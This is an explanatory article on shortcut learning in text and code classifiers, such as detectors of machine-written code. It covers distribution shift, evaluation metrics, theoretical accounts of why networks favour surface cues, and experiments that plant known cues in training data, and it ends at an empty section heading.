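# Shortcut learning in text and code classifiers, and why high in-distribution scores do not predict robustness

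## What a shortcut is and how robustness is measured

Shortcut learning is the tendency of trained classifiers to get the right answers on familiar data by means that stop working on data from elsewhere. One example is the detector in *Detecting Machine-Generated Code in Multiple Programming Languages and Domains* (Khamitov, 2026). Khamitov took ModernBERT, a neural network already trained on a large body of text, and trained it further to tell human-written programs from those written by language models. The detector scored 0.988 out of 1 on held-out programs from the same source as its training examples. On 1,000 programs that brought in new programming languages, new kinds of software and new generators, it scored 0.243, while tossing a coin would have scored about 0.46. The score of the detector in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in the competition that supplied Khamitov's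 data, fell less, from 0.993 to 0.845 on the same measure.

### How a direct classifier learns

Supervised classification starts from n examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ. A classifier is a function f from inputs to labels, and a loss function ℓ puts a number on how wrong each output is. Training searches for the f with the lowest average loss:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. For neural networks the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a mistake made with high confidence adds far more to the loss than one made with low confidence. Users care about the expected loss on future inputs, and the training average stands in for it. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this average estimates the loss for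 the source of the training examples, and that a model that minimises it may do much worse on another source. Two functions that give the same outputs on the training examples also get the same R̂, even if they rely on different properties of the input.

A direct classifier is any model trained end to end to output the training-set labels, whatever type of input it takes. Three families are common in work on text and code.

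The simplest classifier counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters or words, and weights the counts by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its common form, the weight of a term t in a document d is tf(t, d) · log(N / df(t)), where tf is the number of times t occurs in d, N is the number of documents and df(t) is the number that contain t. The weight is zero for a term that occurs in every document and large for one that is frequent in d but rare elsewhere. A linear model multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, sums the results and compares the total with a threshold. The way source code is split into words can be crude. *AICD Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written code, splits programs at whitespace and leaves capitals, punctuation and variable names unchanged. "x=1" is then one term and "x = 1" is three, so the programmer's spacing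 habits affect the model's input.

A different approach starts from handcrafted statistics such as average line length, the share of whitespace or the density of comments. Khamitov's versions used 53 and 58 such statistics. A random forest or a support vector machine can then turn them into a label. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the data. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

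The last family is fine-tuned transformer encoders. A transformer encoder is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into vectors, each computed from the whole sequence. Pre-training on unlabelled text, typically by filling in blanked-out tokens, sets the network's initial weights. Fine-tuning then adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled examples of one task. ModernBERT and CodeBERT are both encoders of this kind, and CodeBERT's pre-training data included program code as well as prose. Nobody chooses the features, so the network can in principle rely on anything in the text.

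### Rules that pass the test for the wrong reason

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location. People would have gone by shape, but nothing in the training data favoured shape over location. Counting white pixels would also have separated the training pictures, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

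Geirhos and colleagues build on this with a series of nested sets of decision rules. The widest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever a picture has a white pixel. The next contains the rules that fit the training set, the third those that also pass a held-out test from the same source, and the innermost those that still work as intended when the data change. Shortcuts pass the held-out test but fail when the data change. Rules based on shape, location and pixel count all get the same score as long as all the test data come from the original source.

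A surface cue is an easily detected property of the input, such as a word, a formatting habit or length, that correlates with the label in one dataset. A core feature determines the label, or stays correlated with it, in every setting of interest. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training set but fails when conditions change, because it relies on a cue that is not part of the task. In the toy pictures, location is the surface cue and shape is the core feature.

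The cue may be only indirectly related to the label. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, divides cues by whether their link to the label comes from the world or from how a dataset was collected. Waterbirds appear over water more often than land birds do, so the background of a photograph predicts the type of bird in the world at large. A photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures predicts it only in that dataset. More careful sampling removes the signature's link to the label but not the background's.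 The survey also explains the field's other name for shortcut learning, "Clever Hans behaviour", which comes from a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces.

### Faults that look similar

Shortcut learning differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has learned quirks of its particular training examples, so its score drops on held-out data from the same source. A model that relies on a shortcut still scores well on those data because they contain the same cue. Collecting more data from the same source usually helps against overfitting but helps much less against shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets contain systematic cues.

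Leakage means that test examples, or near copies of them, are also in the training set, so the classifier can label them from memory. Removing the duplicates lowers the score to what the classifier achieves on examples it has not seen. With a shortcut, there may be no duplicates to remove. The star and moon pictures in the held-out set were all new, and the network still classified them correctly by location.

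Shortcuts can also arise when the labels are correct, as in the toy dataset, where every star is labelled "star". Random labelling errors only limit how high the held-out score can go. Systematic errors are harder to distinguish from shortcuts. If annotators mark every heavily commented program as machine-written, for example, comments will predict the label in the held-out data too. Distinguishing the two problems requires checking the labels by hand.

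An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often invisibly, to flip a model's output. It is a single input, usually found by a search against a particular model, whereas a shortcut is a decision rule that can fail on ordinary data without an attacker. Geirhos and colleagues still regard adversarial examples as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning, because the small alterations change patterns that do predict the label in the dataset.

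### How the data can change

Whether a shortcut is harmful depends on how the new data differ from the training data. Liu and colleagues define distribution shift generally as P(X, Y | source) ≠ P(X, Y | target). This means that inputs X and labels Y occur together with different probabilities in the source and target data, which can happen in very different ways.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), does not. One example from Liu and colleagues is a classifier trained to tell chairs from bikes in photographs and then applied to paintings, where a chair should still be labeled a chair. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) distinguishes the case where the new data contain attribute values absent from training, such as a new programming language.

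Under label shift, the proportions of the classes, p(y), change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia predictor trained when 0.1% of patients have the disease and still in use during an outbreak. There are now many more pneumonia patients, but their X-rays look the same as before. Lipton and colleagues show that under pure label shift, the distribution of any fixed classifier's outputs within each true class doesn't change. A predictor that caught 90% of pneumonia cases before the outbreak would therefore still catch 90% during it.

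A shortcut fails most severely when the relation between cue and label changes. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, models restaurant reviews by people who tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each make up (1 + α)/4 of the data, while negative pizza reviews and positive sushi reviews each make up (1 − α)/4, with α between −1 and 1. A rule that predicts "positive" for pizza and "negative" for sushi is therefore right with probability (1 + α)/2, which is 90% at α = 0.8. Among reviewers with the opposite tastes, at α = −0.8, the same rule is right only 10% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

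Judged by whole texts, this reversal is covariate shift, because only the mix of texts is different. It is easy to mistake for concept shift, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines as a change in p(y|x) with p(x) fixed, so that the same input deserves a different label. A review that calls the pizza greasy is negative in both populations, but the probability of the label given the word "pizza" alone has changed. Knowing that a test involves covariate shift is therefore little help in predicting how hard the test will be for a given classifier.

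Real tests tend to combine these changes. Khamitov's test sample includes five programming languages that the training set lacks, and the share of machine-written programs falls from 52.3% to 22.3%.

### The dispute over "spurious"

Much of the literature calls the cues behind shortcuts "spurious correlations". In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a common cause. Machine-learning researchers mostly mean something else. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. In far more papers, a correlation counted as spurious because it failed to generalise (126 papers) or was irrelevant to the task (104). Other reasons were that it could do harm (80) or that a person would not have used it (53). A paper could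 fall under several headings.

A correlation can be spurious by the causal criterion but not by the practical ones, and vice versa. For example, tidal range and the brightness of the night rise and fall together because the phase of the moon drives both. Changing one would not change the other, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense. But it is stable, and Bell and Wang point out that a model could use it to predict the tides reasonably well.

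*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes a feature by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature changes the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks it produces the label. For the sentiment of a film review, the director's name is low on both, so a classifier should ignore it. In natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a negation word such as "not" is often high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a classifier needs it but cannot rely on it alone.

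Yet according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words such as "not" correlate with contradiction in sentences that crowd workers wrote for benchmarks, but not in text from more natural conditions. Negation does affect the label, but its correlation with the label is unreliable because it depends on where the text comes from.

In 2021, Gardner and colleagues proposed treating every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, because context can always reverse what a word contributes. Eisenstein argues that this definition is too broad. In his toy grammar, individual words carry no information about the label only if tastes in food are perfectly balanced and exactly half the sentences in both positive and negative reviews contain a negation. Real text will rarely meet these conditions, so the definition would make "amazing" as suspect as "pizza".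 He concludes that it takes domain knowledge to tell which correlations threaten robustness.

Defining core features by their stability avoids the causal question but requires researchers to specify the settings in which the link between feature and label should hold. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely do this. No classifier can generalise to every conceivable distribution, so "robust" is meaningful only relative to a named range of conditions.

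### Precision, recall and macro-F1

Tests of robustness compare an in-distribution score with an out-of-distribution score, which is the same measure taken on examples from a different source. In code detection the usual measure is macro-F1. With "machine-written" as the positive class, let TP be the number of machine-written programs that the detector flags, FP the number of human-written programs it flags, and FN the number of machine-written programs it misses. Then:

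- Precision P = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall R = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)
- Macro-F1 = (F1 for machine + F1 for human) / 2

The F1 for the human class comes from the same formulas with the roles of the classes exchanged.

In *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CodeBERT. On unseen languages and domains, the model had a precision of 0.2210, a recall of 0.8789 and an F1 of 0.3532. The counts below are reconstructed, assuming the test set had the same class mix as Khamitov's 1,000 programs, and they match all three figures to four decimals.

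| | Detector answers "machine" | Detector answers "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 196 | 27 | 223 |
| Human-written | 691 | 86 | 777 |

For the machine class, precision is 196/887 and recall is 196/223, giving the published F1 of 0.353. For the human class, precision is 86/113 and recall is only 86/777, giving an F1 of 0.193. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.273. Because the published score covers only the machine class, comparing it with other teams' macro-F1 would make the detector look better than it is. The detector's precision for the machine class, 0.221, is almost equal to the share of machine-written programs in the sample, 0.223, so a program it flagged was no more likely to be machine-written than one drawn at random.

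Macro-F1 gives both classes equal weight however rare one of them is, so a detector can't score well by always predicting the more common class. On these 1,000 programs, a detector that labels everything "human" is right 77.7% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.437 because its F1 for the machine class is zero. Labeling everything "machine" gives 0.182, and choosing between the two labels at random with equal probability gives about 0.458.

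Macro-F1 still changes with the class proportions. A detector that recognises 90% of each class has a macro-F1 of 0.90 on an even mix. If machine-written programs make up a tenth of the test set, every 1,000 programs yield 90 correct flags and 90 false ones. Precision for the machine class falls to 0.5 and macro-F1 to 0.79, although the detector still recognises 90% of each class. A drop in macro-F1 is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut when the class proportions have also changed. Recall within each class is more informative because, by Lipton and colleagues' result, pure label shift does not change it.

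## Why training on labels favours surface cues

A classifier can learn a shortcut for two reasons. Relying on the surface cue may give the highest accuracy on data like the training set, in which case even a perfect learner would do it. But a classifier can also learn to rely on the cue even when a core feature predicts the label perfectly, and the explanation must then be how the classifier learns.

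### When the best classifier follows the cue

Suppose a detector of machine-written code sees only two yes-or-no properties of each program. One is a surface cue, say a comment above every function, that points to the right label for 95% of the training programs in each class. The other is a core feature that points to the right label for 85% of programs, wherever they come from. Half the programs are machine-written, and within each class the two properties are independent. Let s be +1 if the cue points to "machine" and −1 if it points to "human", and define c in the same way for the core feature. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds are a simple sum:

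ln [P(machine | s, c) / P(human | s, c)] = s · ln(0.95/0.05) + c · ln(0.85/0.15) = 2.94s + 1.73c

The most accurate classifier predicts "machine" when this sum is positive. Since 2.94 is larger than 1.73, the sum always has the same sign as s, and the core feature affects only the classifier's confidence. The cue and the core feature disagree on 18.5% of the training programs. The cue is right in 77% of those cases, so a classifier that followed the core feature instead would be less accurate.

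| Share of test programs on which the cue is right | 95% (as in training) | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best in-distribution classifier | 95% | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy of the core feature alone | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy of the best in-distribution classifier with a second, independent 85% core feature | 96.5% | 85% | 74.8% |

More training data from the same source would only bring the estimated weights closer to 2.94 and 1.73. A larger model wouldn't help either, because no function of s and c is right more than 95% of the time on this distribution. Adding a second core feature does help, as the last row of the table shows. When the two core features agree, their combined weight is 3.47, enough to outweigh the cue. Accuracy then falls much less when the cue reverses, although the classifier still does worse than the core features alone.

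Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours, comes close to this situation. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training set, 80% in the other and 10% in the test set. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) reports that a network trained in the standard way scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test set. The same kind of network trained on greyscale images scored 73.5% and 73.0%. Colour alone would have given 10% on the test set, so the first network must have used shape to some extent.

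All this depends on the cue carrying information about the label that the core features lack. If the core features determine the label completely, the cue cannot improve the best possible classifier.

### When a core feature is already perfect

Networks can rely on the cue even then. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this partly to discriminative training, in which any feature that separates the classes is enough, whether or not it defines them. That explains why a network can learn only one feature, but not why it learns the cue rather than a defining feature.

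Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tried to explain the preference for surface cues by the complexity of features. They measured a feature's complexity as the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible from that feature alone. A feature whose positive values all belong to one class and negative values to the other needs one piece. In their "5-slab" features, the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, so separating them takes four pieces.

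The team trained networks on inputs with one linear feature and many slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. They then replaced the values of some features with values from other examples to break their link to the label. Scrambling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the slab features at once left accuracy unchanged, even when there were 249 of them. The networks were able to learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples when the linear feature was removed.

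Four standard image networks relied only on the digit when classifying pictures made by stacking a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or truck. One of them, GoogLeNet, could distinguish the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

This tendency to learn the simplest predictive feature is called simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of it for a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on the hidden weights only, with a hinge loss (which is zero once an example is on the right side by a fixed margin). Each input has d coordinates. A linear coordinate and a 3-slab coordinate each predict the label perfectly, and the rest are random noise. With high probability, after a constant number of steps, the network has almost no test error and its weight on the linear coordinate is roughly √d times its weight on the slab coordinate.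 The slab weight hardly moves from its random starting value.

In another experiment, the linear feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while every 7-slab feature still predicted it perfectly. The networks relied on the linear feature anyway and scored 94% to 95% on held-out data. Simplicity bias therefore lowered the in-distribution score too, and a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not remove the gap.

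These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings apply more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work used partly synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature. They define the bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. It is still unclear how to count the linear pieces of a feature such as an indentation habit when the network has been pretrained on code.

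### How one feature holds back the others

The cross-entropy loss is a more direct cause, because it reduces a training example's influence as the model becomes more confident in the correct label. If m is the log-odds that the model gives to the correct label, the example's effect on the model's weights is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. This factor is 0.5 for an undecided model, 0.05 at m = 2.94 and 0.007 at m = 5. Once the model classifies an example confidently from a surface cue, that example contributes little to learning anything else.

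In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) describe an effect they named "gradient starvation". In their analysis, the most frequent features in a class slow down the learning of rarer ones.

Pezeshki and colleagues later gave it a general definition. They studied very wide networks in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where the weights move so little that the output is nearly a linear function of them. In this regime, the outputs on the training set decompose into separate directions, which serve as the features. Each feature j has a strength sⱼ and a response zⱼ, which measures how much the network's output uses it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the response to feature 2 at the end of training:

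dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

They prove that this happens whenever s₁² > s₂² and the two features are coupled (occur together in the training examples). The proof assumes two classes, cross-entropy loss with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and weak coupling.

In a toy experiment, a small change to the data led a network with 500 hidden units to rely on a simpler cue. The two classes first formed interlocking curves in the plane, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used almost only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, a different optimiser and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary.

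Pezeshki and colleagues point out that gradient starvation can also protect the network from overfitting by suppressing weaker features, when the dominant feature is equally reliable in the test data. The same process may therefore raise the in-distribution score and lower the out-of-distribution score.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, also in the NTK regime, that a network learns the cue faster than the core feature early in training. In the paper's model of the data, this happens when the cue is frequent and stronger than the core feature. The proof covers only the start of training, so it does not establish whether the network later learns the core feature equally well.

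### The role of counterexamples

A cue that is right 95% of the time has counterexamples in the training set, and in the simplest case they stop the classifier from using it. Suppose the core feature c always equals the label, the cue s usually does, and both are coded as +1 or −1. A linear classifier computes w_c·c + w_s·s. A max-margin classifier, such as a support vector machine, uses the smallest weights that put every training example on the right side by at least 1. Examples where the cue matches the label require w_c + w_s ≥ 1, and examples where it doesn't require w_c − w_s ≥ 1. The solution is w_c = 1 and w_s = 0, so a single counterexample removes the cue, however many examples support it.

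*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why real classifiers fail, using a task kept deliberately easy so that noisy or complicated core features cannot explain a failure. The core features predict the label perfectly and have the same distribution in training and test data. The surface cue takes only two values in training, is independent of the core features given the label, and enters the model as a separate input.

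They found one explanation in the geometry of real data. As a training set grows, the weights needed to separate all its examples by core features grow too, probably because larger sets contain more hard cases. The few examples that contradict the cue therefore need much smaller weights than the whole set. A max-margin classifier can save on weights by letting the cue handle the majority and using the core features mainly for the exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. Let r be the norm of the weights needed for the exceptions alone divided by the norm needed for the whole training set, in both cases without the cue. With a cue of ±1, the weight on the cue satisfies

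1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

At r = 0.04, w_s is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified. As r approaches 1, the upper limit on w_s approaches zero and the cue loses its influence. The researchers assume without proof that the weights grow, as observed on two image datasets.

Their other explanation, statistical skew, is about how long training takes. Early on, the loss is about the same for every example, so each update follows the average of the data. If the cue is right with probability p, that average raises the cue's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.9 for a 95% cue. Later updates can undo this, but by then the gradients are small. For data without geometric skew, the ratio of the cue's contribution to that of the core features shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time.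 At that rate, the ratio at 1,000 units of training time does not halve until 1,000,000 units. The decline is slower still for a stronger cue. The proof covers linear classifiers trained with an exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy.

To separate the two effects in neural networks, the researchers made a balanced image set in which every picture appeared once with a cue that matched its label and once with a cue that contradicted it. They then copied the matching pictures until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the unbalanced set were more sensitive to changes in the cue than those trained on the balanced set.

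*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) extends the analysis to a core feature that no linear model can use. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs, so it depends on their combination and neither is informative alone. Negation in text has a similar structure, because "not" turns "good" into criticism and "bad" into praise. A third input is a simple cue that contradicts the label in a share q of the examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers of a two-layer network, using a fresh batch of data at each step.

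The network learns the cue first and exponentially fast. As the number of input dimensions d goes to infinity, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples that agree with the cue and 0% on those that contradict it. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn XOR without the cue. The proof requires the fraction of counterexamples, q, to be well below 1/log d, so they must become vanishingly rare as d grows.

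Results are better when q stays constant. In simulations with 100 dimensions and a large enough q, some neurons began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly, although other neurons continued to encode the cue. An idealised calculation for a single neuron suggests why q matters. The cue's influence stops growing at a margin of ln((1 − q)/q), which is again 2.94 for a 95% cue. The core feature then grows at a rate of 2q(1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/q). If the core feature starts at a size of 0.01, it takes about 22 times as long to overtake the cue at q = 0.001 as at q = 0.05.

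This seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' results, in which networks never learned the slabs even though the linear feature pointed to the wrong label on 5% of examples. The difference may come from memorisation. Those networks reached 98% to 99.9% accuracy on their training data but only about 95% on new data, so they had apparently memorised the exceptions one by one. A network trained on fresh data at every step can't memorise them. Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over a fixed training set, which is closer to Shah and colleagues' setting.

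### Why validation does not reveal the shortcut

Developers usually choose between models by their score on held-out data from the training source. If two rules f and g give the same answer on every input that this source produces, they also have the same expected score there, whatever they do elsewhere. More generally, their in-distribution accuracies can differ by at most the probability that they disagree:

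|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P(f(x) ≠ g(x))

Suppose a cue rule and a core rule disagree on one program in a thousand. A validation set of 1,000 programs then has a 37% chance of containing no disagreement. On a new source where the two rules always disagree, one could score 100% and the other zero. A bigger validation set measures the in-distribution difference more precisely, but that difference is at most 0.1 percentage points.

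When several rules score equally well, other factors, such as the architecture or even the random seed, determine which one a network learns. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that learned to tell stars from moons by location because it was fully connected, with separate weights for each position. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights across the whole picture, could not have taken that shortcut.

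In the 95%/85% example, validation accuracy is ten points higher for the cue rule, so selecting models by validation accuracy favours reliance on the cue. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) show in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that this can also happen when the cue carries no information about the label beyond what the core features provide. In their linear model, the label depends only on the core features and random noise, while the cue is correlated with the core features. To measure reliance on the cue, they pair it with core features from an unrelated example and compute the covariance C between the model's output and the cue's original label. A model that ignores the cue has C = 0.

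When there is enough data to determine the weights, ordinary least squares has an expected C, the measure of reliance on the cue, of zero. A correlation between cue and label is therefore not enough to produce a shortcut. Adding a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, makes the model rely on the cue. The penalty shrinks the weights on the core features, and the correlated cue partly compensates. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest in-distribution test loss lies in a range where C is positive and still increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty by validation loss will therefore tend to choose a model that relies on the cue. The proofs assume normally distributed inputs, but experiments on coloured digits and natural images show similar behaviour.

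### What bounds the error on new data

Learning theory can say what else one would need to know. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound a classifier's error on a target distribution T by its error on the source S and three further terms. Let H be the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

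ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d̂(U_S, U_T) + 4·√[(2d·log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

- ε_S(h) is the error on the source, which a validation set estimates.
- d̂(U_S, U_T) is the divergence between unlabelled samples U_S and U_T from the source and the target. The underlying divergence takes the two classifiers in H whose rate of disagreement changes most between source and target, and doubles that change.
- The square-root term allows for estimating the divergence from samples of m′ inputs each. Here d is the VC dimension of H, a standard measure of its flexibility. The term shrinks as m′ grows.
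- λ is the smallest value of ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) that any single classifier in H achieves. It is large when no classifier in H works well on both distributions.

Validation on source data measures only ε_S(h), the classifier's error on the source distribution. Estimating the divergence between the source and target distributions requires target inputs but no labels. Estimating λ, the lowest combined source and target error that any single classifier in the hypothesis class can achieve, requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that when λ is large, training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good target classifier.

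The terms can be calculated for the 95%/85% example if H contains only the cue rule and the core rule, and the samples are large enough to ignore the square-root term. If the cue is right 10% of the time in the target, the two rules disagree on 18.5% of source programs and 78% of target programs, so half the divergence is 0.78 − 0.185 = 0.595. The core rule has the smaller combined error, so λ = 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. The bound for the cue rule is 0.05 + 0.595 + 0.30 = 0.945, just above its true target error of 0.90.

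For the core rule, the bound is 0.15 + 0.595 + 0.30 = 1.045, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The rule's actual target error is 0.15. The divergence and λ are the same for every classifier in H, so the bound ranks classifiers by source error alone and puts the cue rule first. It can indicate that a shift is dangerous, but not which classifier will stay accurate under it.

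### Where the proofs stop

None of these proofs describes the training of a detector like Khamitov's. Nagarajan and colleagues study linear models, as do Bombari and Mondelli in their main theorem, which are reasonably close to classifiers based on n-gram counts. Shah and colleagues and LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse small networks that start from random weights. Results in the NTK regime assume that a network's internal features barely change during training. A fine-tuned encoder, by contrast, starts with features from pre-training, and those features affect which cues are easy to learn. Random forests do not learn by gradient descent, so the accounts of starvation and slow convergence do not apply to them.

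The theories do not agree on a single cause either. Nagarajan and colleagues expect complex tasks to bring failure modes beyond the two skews, and leave open whether one remedy could deal with them all. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proves that if a task has a core feature and a classifier's accuracy is strictly between 0 and 1, there must be a shortcut feature related to that core feature. The theorem covers almost every real classifier, but only because its definition of a shortcut feature is very broad. Even an error caused by too little training data would count, although more data from the same source could fix it.

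Every guarantee also depends on an assumption about how the data will change. In the 95%/85% example, there could be a second target population in which the cue is right 85% of the time and the other property only 10%. Its unlabelled programs would have the same proportion of each combination of s and c as those of the first target population, but the cue rule would have an error of 0.15 and the other rule 0.90. No amount of source data or unlabelled target data could distinguish the two populations. Calling c the core feature rules out the second population by assumption, and only target labels or knowledge of the task can justify that assumption.

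## Experiments that plant a known cue in the training data

Theories of shortcut learning are hard to test on ordinary datasets, because nobody knows all the cues the datasets contain or how closely each one correlates with the label. Several research groups have therefore planted a cue in training data, trained classifiers on that data and measured the errors when the cue no longer matched the label. If the experimenter changes only the cue, the cue must cause any difference in errors.

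### The common design

Most of these experiments vary how well the cue predicts the label in training, how easily a model can detect it, or both. At test time, the experimenter removes the cue or reverses it so that it points to the wrong label.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a recent experiment of this kind on fine-tuned language models. In one task, the model judges whether the solution to a maths problem is correct, and the text includes somebody's opinion of the solution. The cue strength p is the share of wrong solutions that come with the opinion "incorrect", and a share 1 − p of the right solutions come with the same opinion. The opinion is uninformative at p = 0.5 and fully determines the label at p = 1. The controls are reference models trained on balanced data, where each opinion is equally common under both labels.

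Experimenters plant a cue mainly by editing the texts or by choosing which texts to keep. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) edits texts by inserting a token associated with the class before neutral function words. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) selects from real restaurant reviews, keeping the positive ones that mention ambiance and the negative ones that don't. This leaves 4,038 training examples, with 4,279 counterexamples for testing. Editing gives the experimenter exact control but can produce odd text. Selection keeps the text natural but may bring in other differences, since reviews that mention ambiance may also be longer or come from more expensive restaurants.

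### Extractability and evidence

Some features are easier than others to read from a pre-trained network before fine-tuning. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether this difference predicts which features the network will use after fine-tuning. In their training data, a target feature t determines the label, and a cue s usually accompanies it. Most examples have both features or neither, so a classifier can label them correctly using either one. The "s-only" examples contain the cue without the target feature, which shows that the cue does not determine the label.

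The researchers measured how extractable a feature is by its minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values to someone who already has the inputs. The values are sent in blocks. A classifier trained on the blocks already sent assigns probabilities to the values in the next block, and that block takes a number of bits equal to the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities given to the true values. A feature that a classifier learns quickly and accurately therefore has a low MDL. The ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t), where s is the cue and t is the target feature, is high when the target feature is easy to extract relative to the cue.

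In a synthetic task, a small network read sequences of ten numbers, and the cue was the presence of the number 2. The training set had 200,000 sequences, of which between 0% and 50% were s-only examples, meaning they contained the cue but not the target feature. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect as the cue, the network made no errors once s-only examples made up 0.1% of the training set. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, its minimum description length (MDL) was about a thousand times that of the cue, and the network still made errors even when s-only examples made up a large part of the training set.

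The team then fine-tuned pre-trained language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Each of the 20 datasets paired a grammatical rule with a cue and started from 2,000 examples. In one, the rule was that the verb must agree with its subject, and the cue was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" follows the rule and contains the cue, while the ungrammatical version with "wounds" contains only the cue.

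For each dataset, the researchers recorded the smallest share of s-only examples at which the model reached an F-score above 0.99. This share tended to be smaller when the rule was more extractable relative to the cue. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the required share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa (a text encoder closely related to BERT), −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the rule was easier to extract than the cue, T5 learned it even from data with no s-only examples.

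The experiment establishes the effect of evidence more firmly than the effect of extractability. The researchers directly controlled the share of s-only examples, but extractability depended on the rule and cue they chose, and they acknowledge that they have not shown it to be a cause. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to models trained by reward instead of labelled examples. According to *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), the measure is harder to apply when a model learns from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

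### When RoBERTa adopts the linguistic rule

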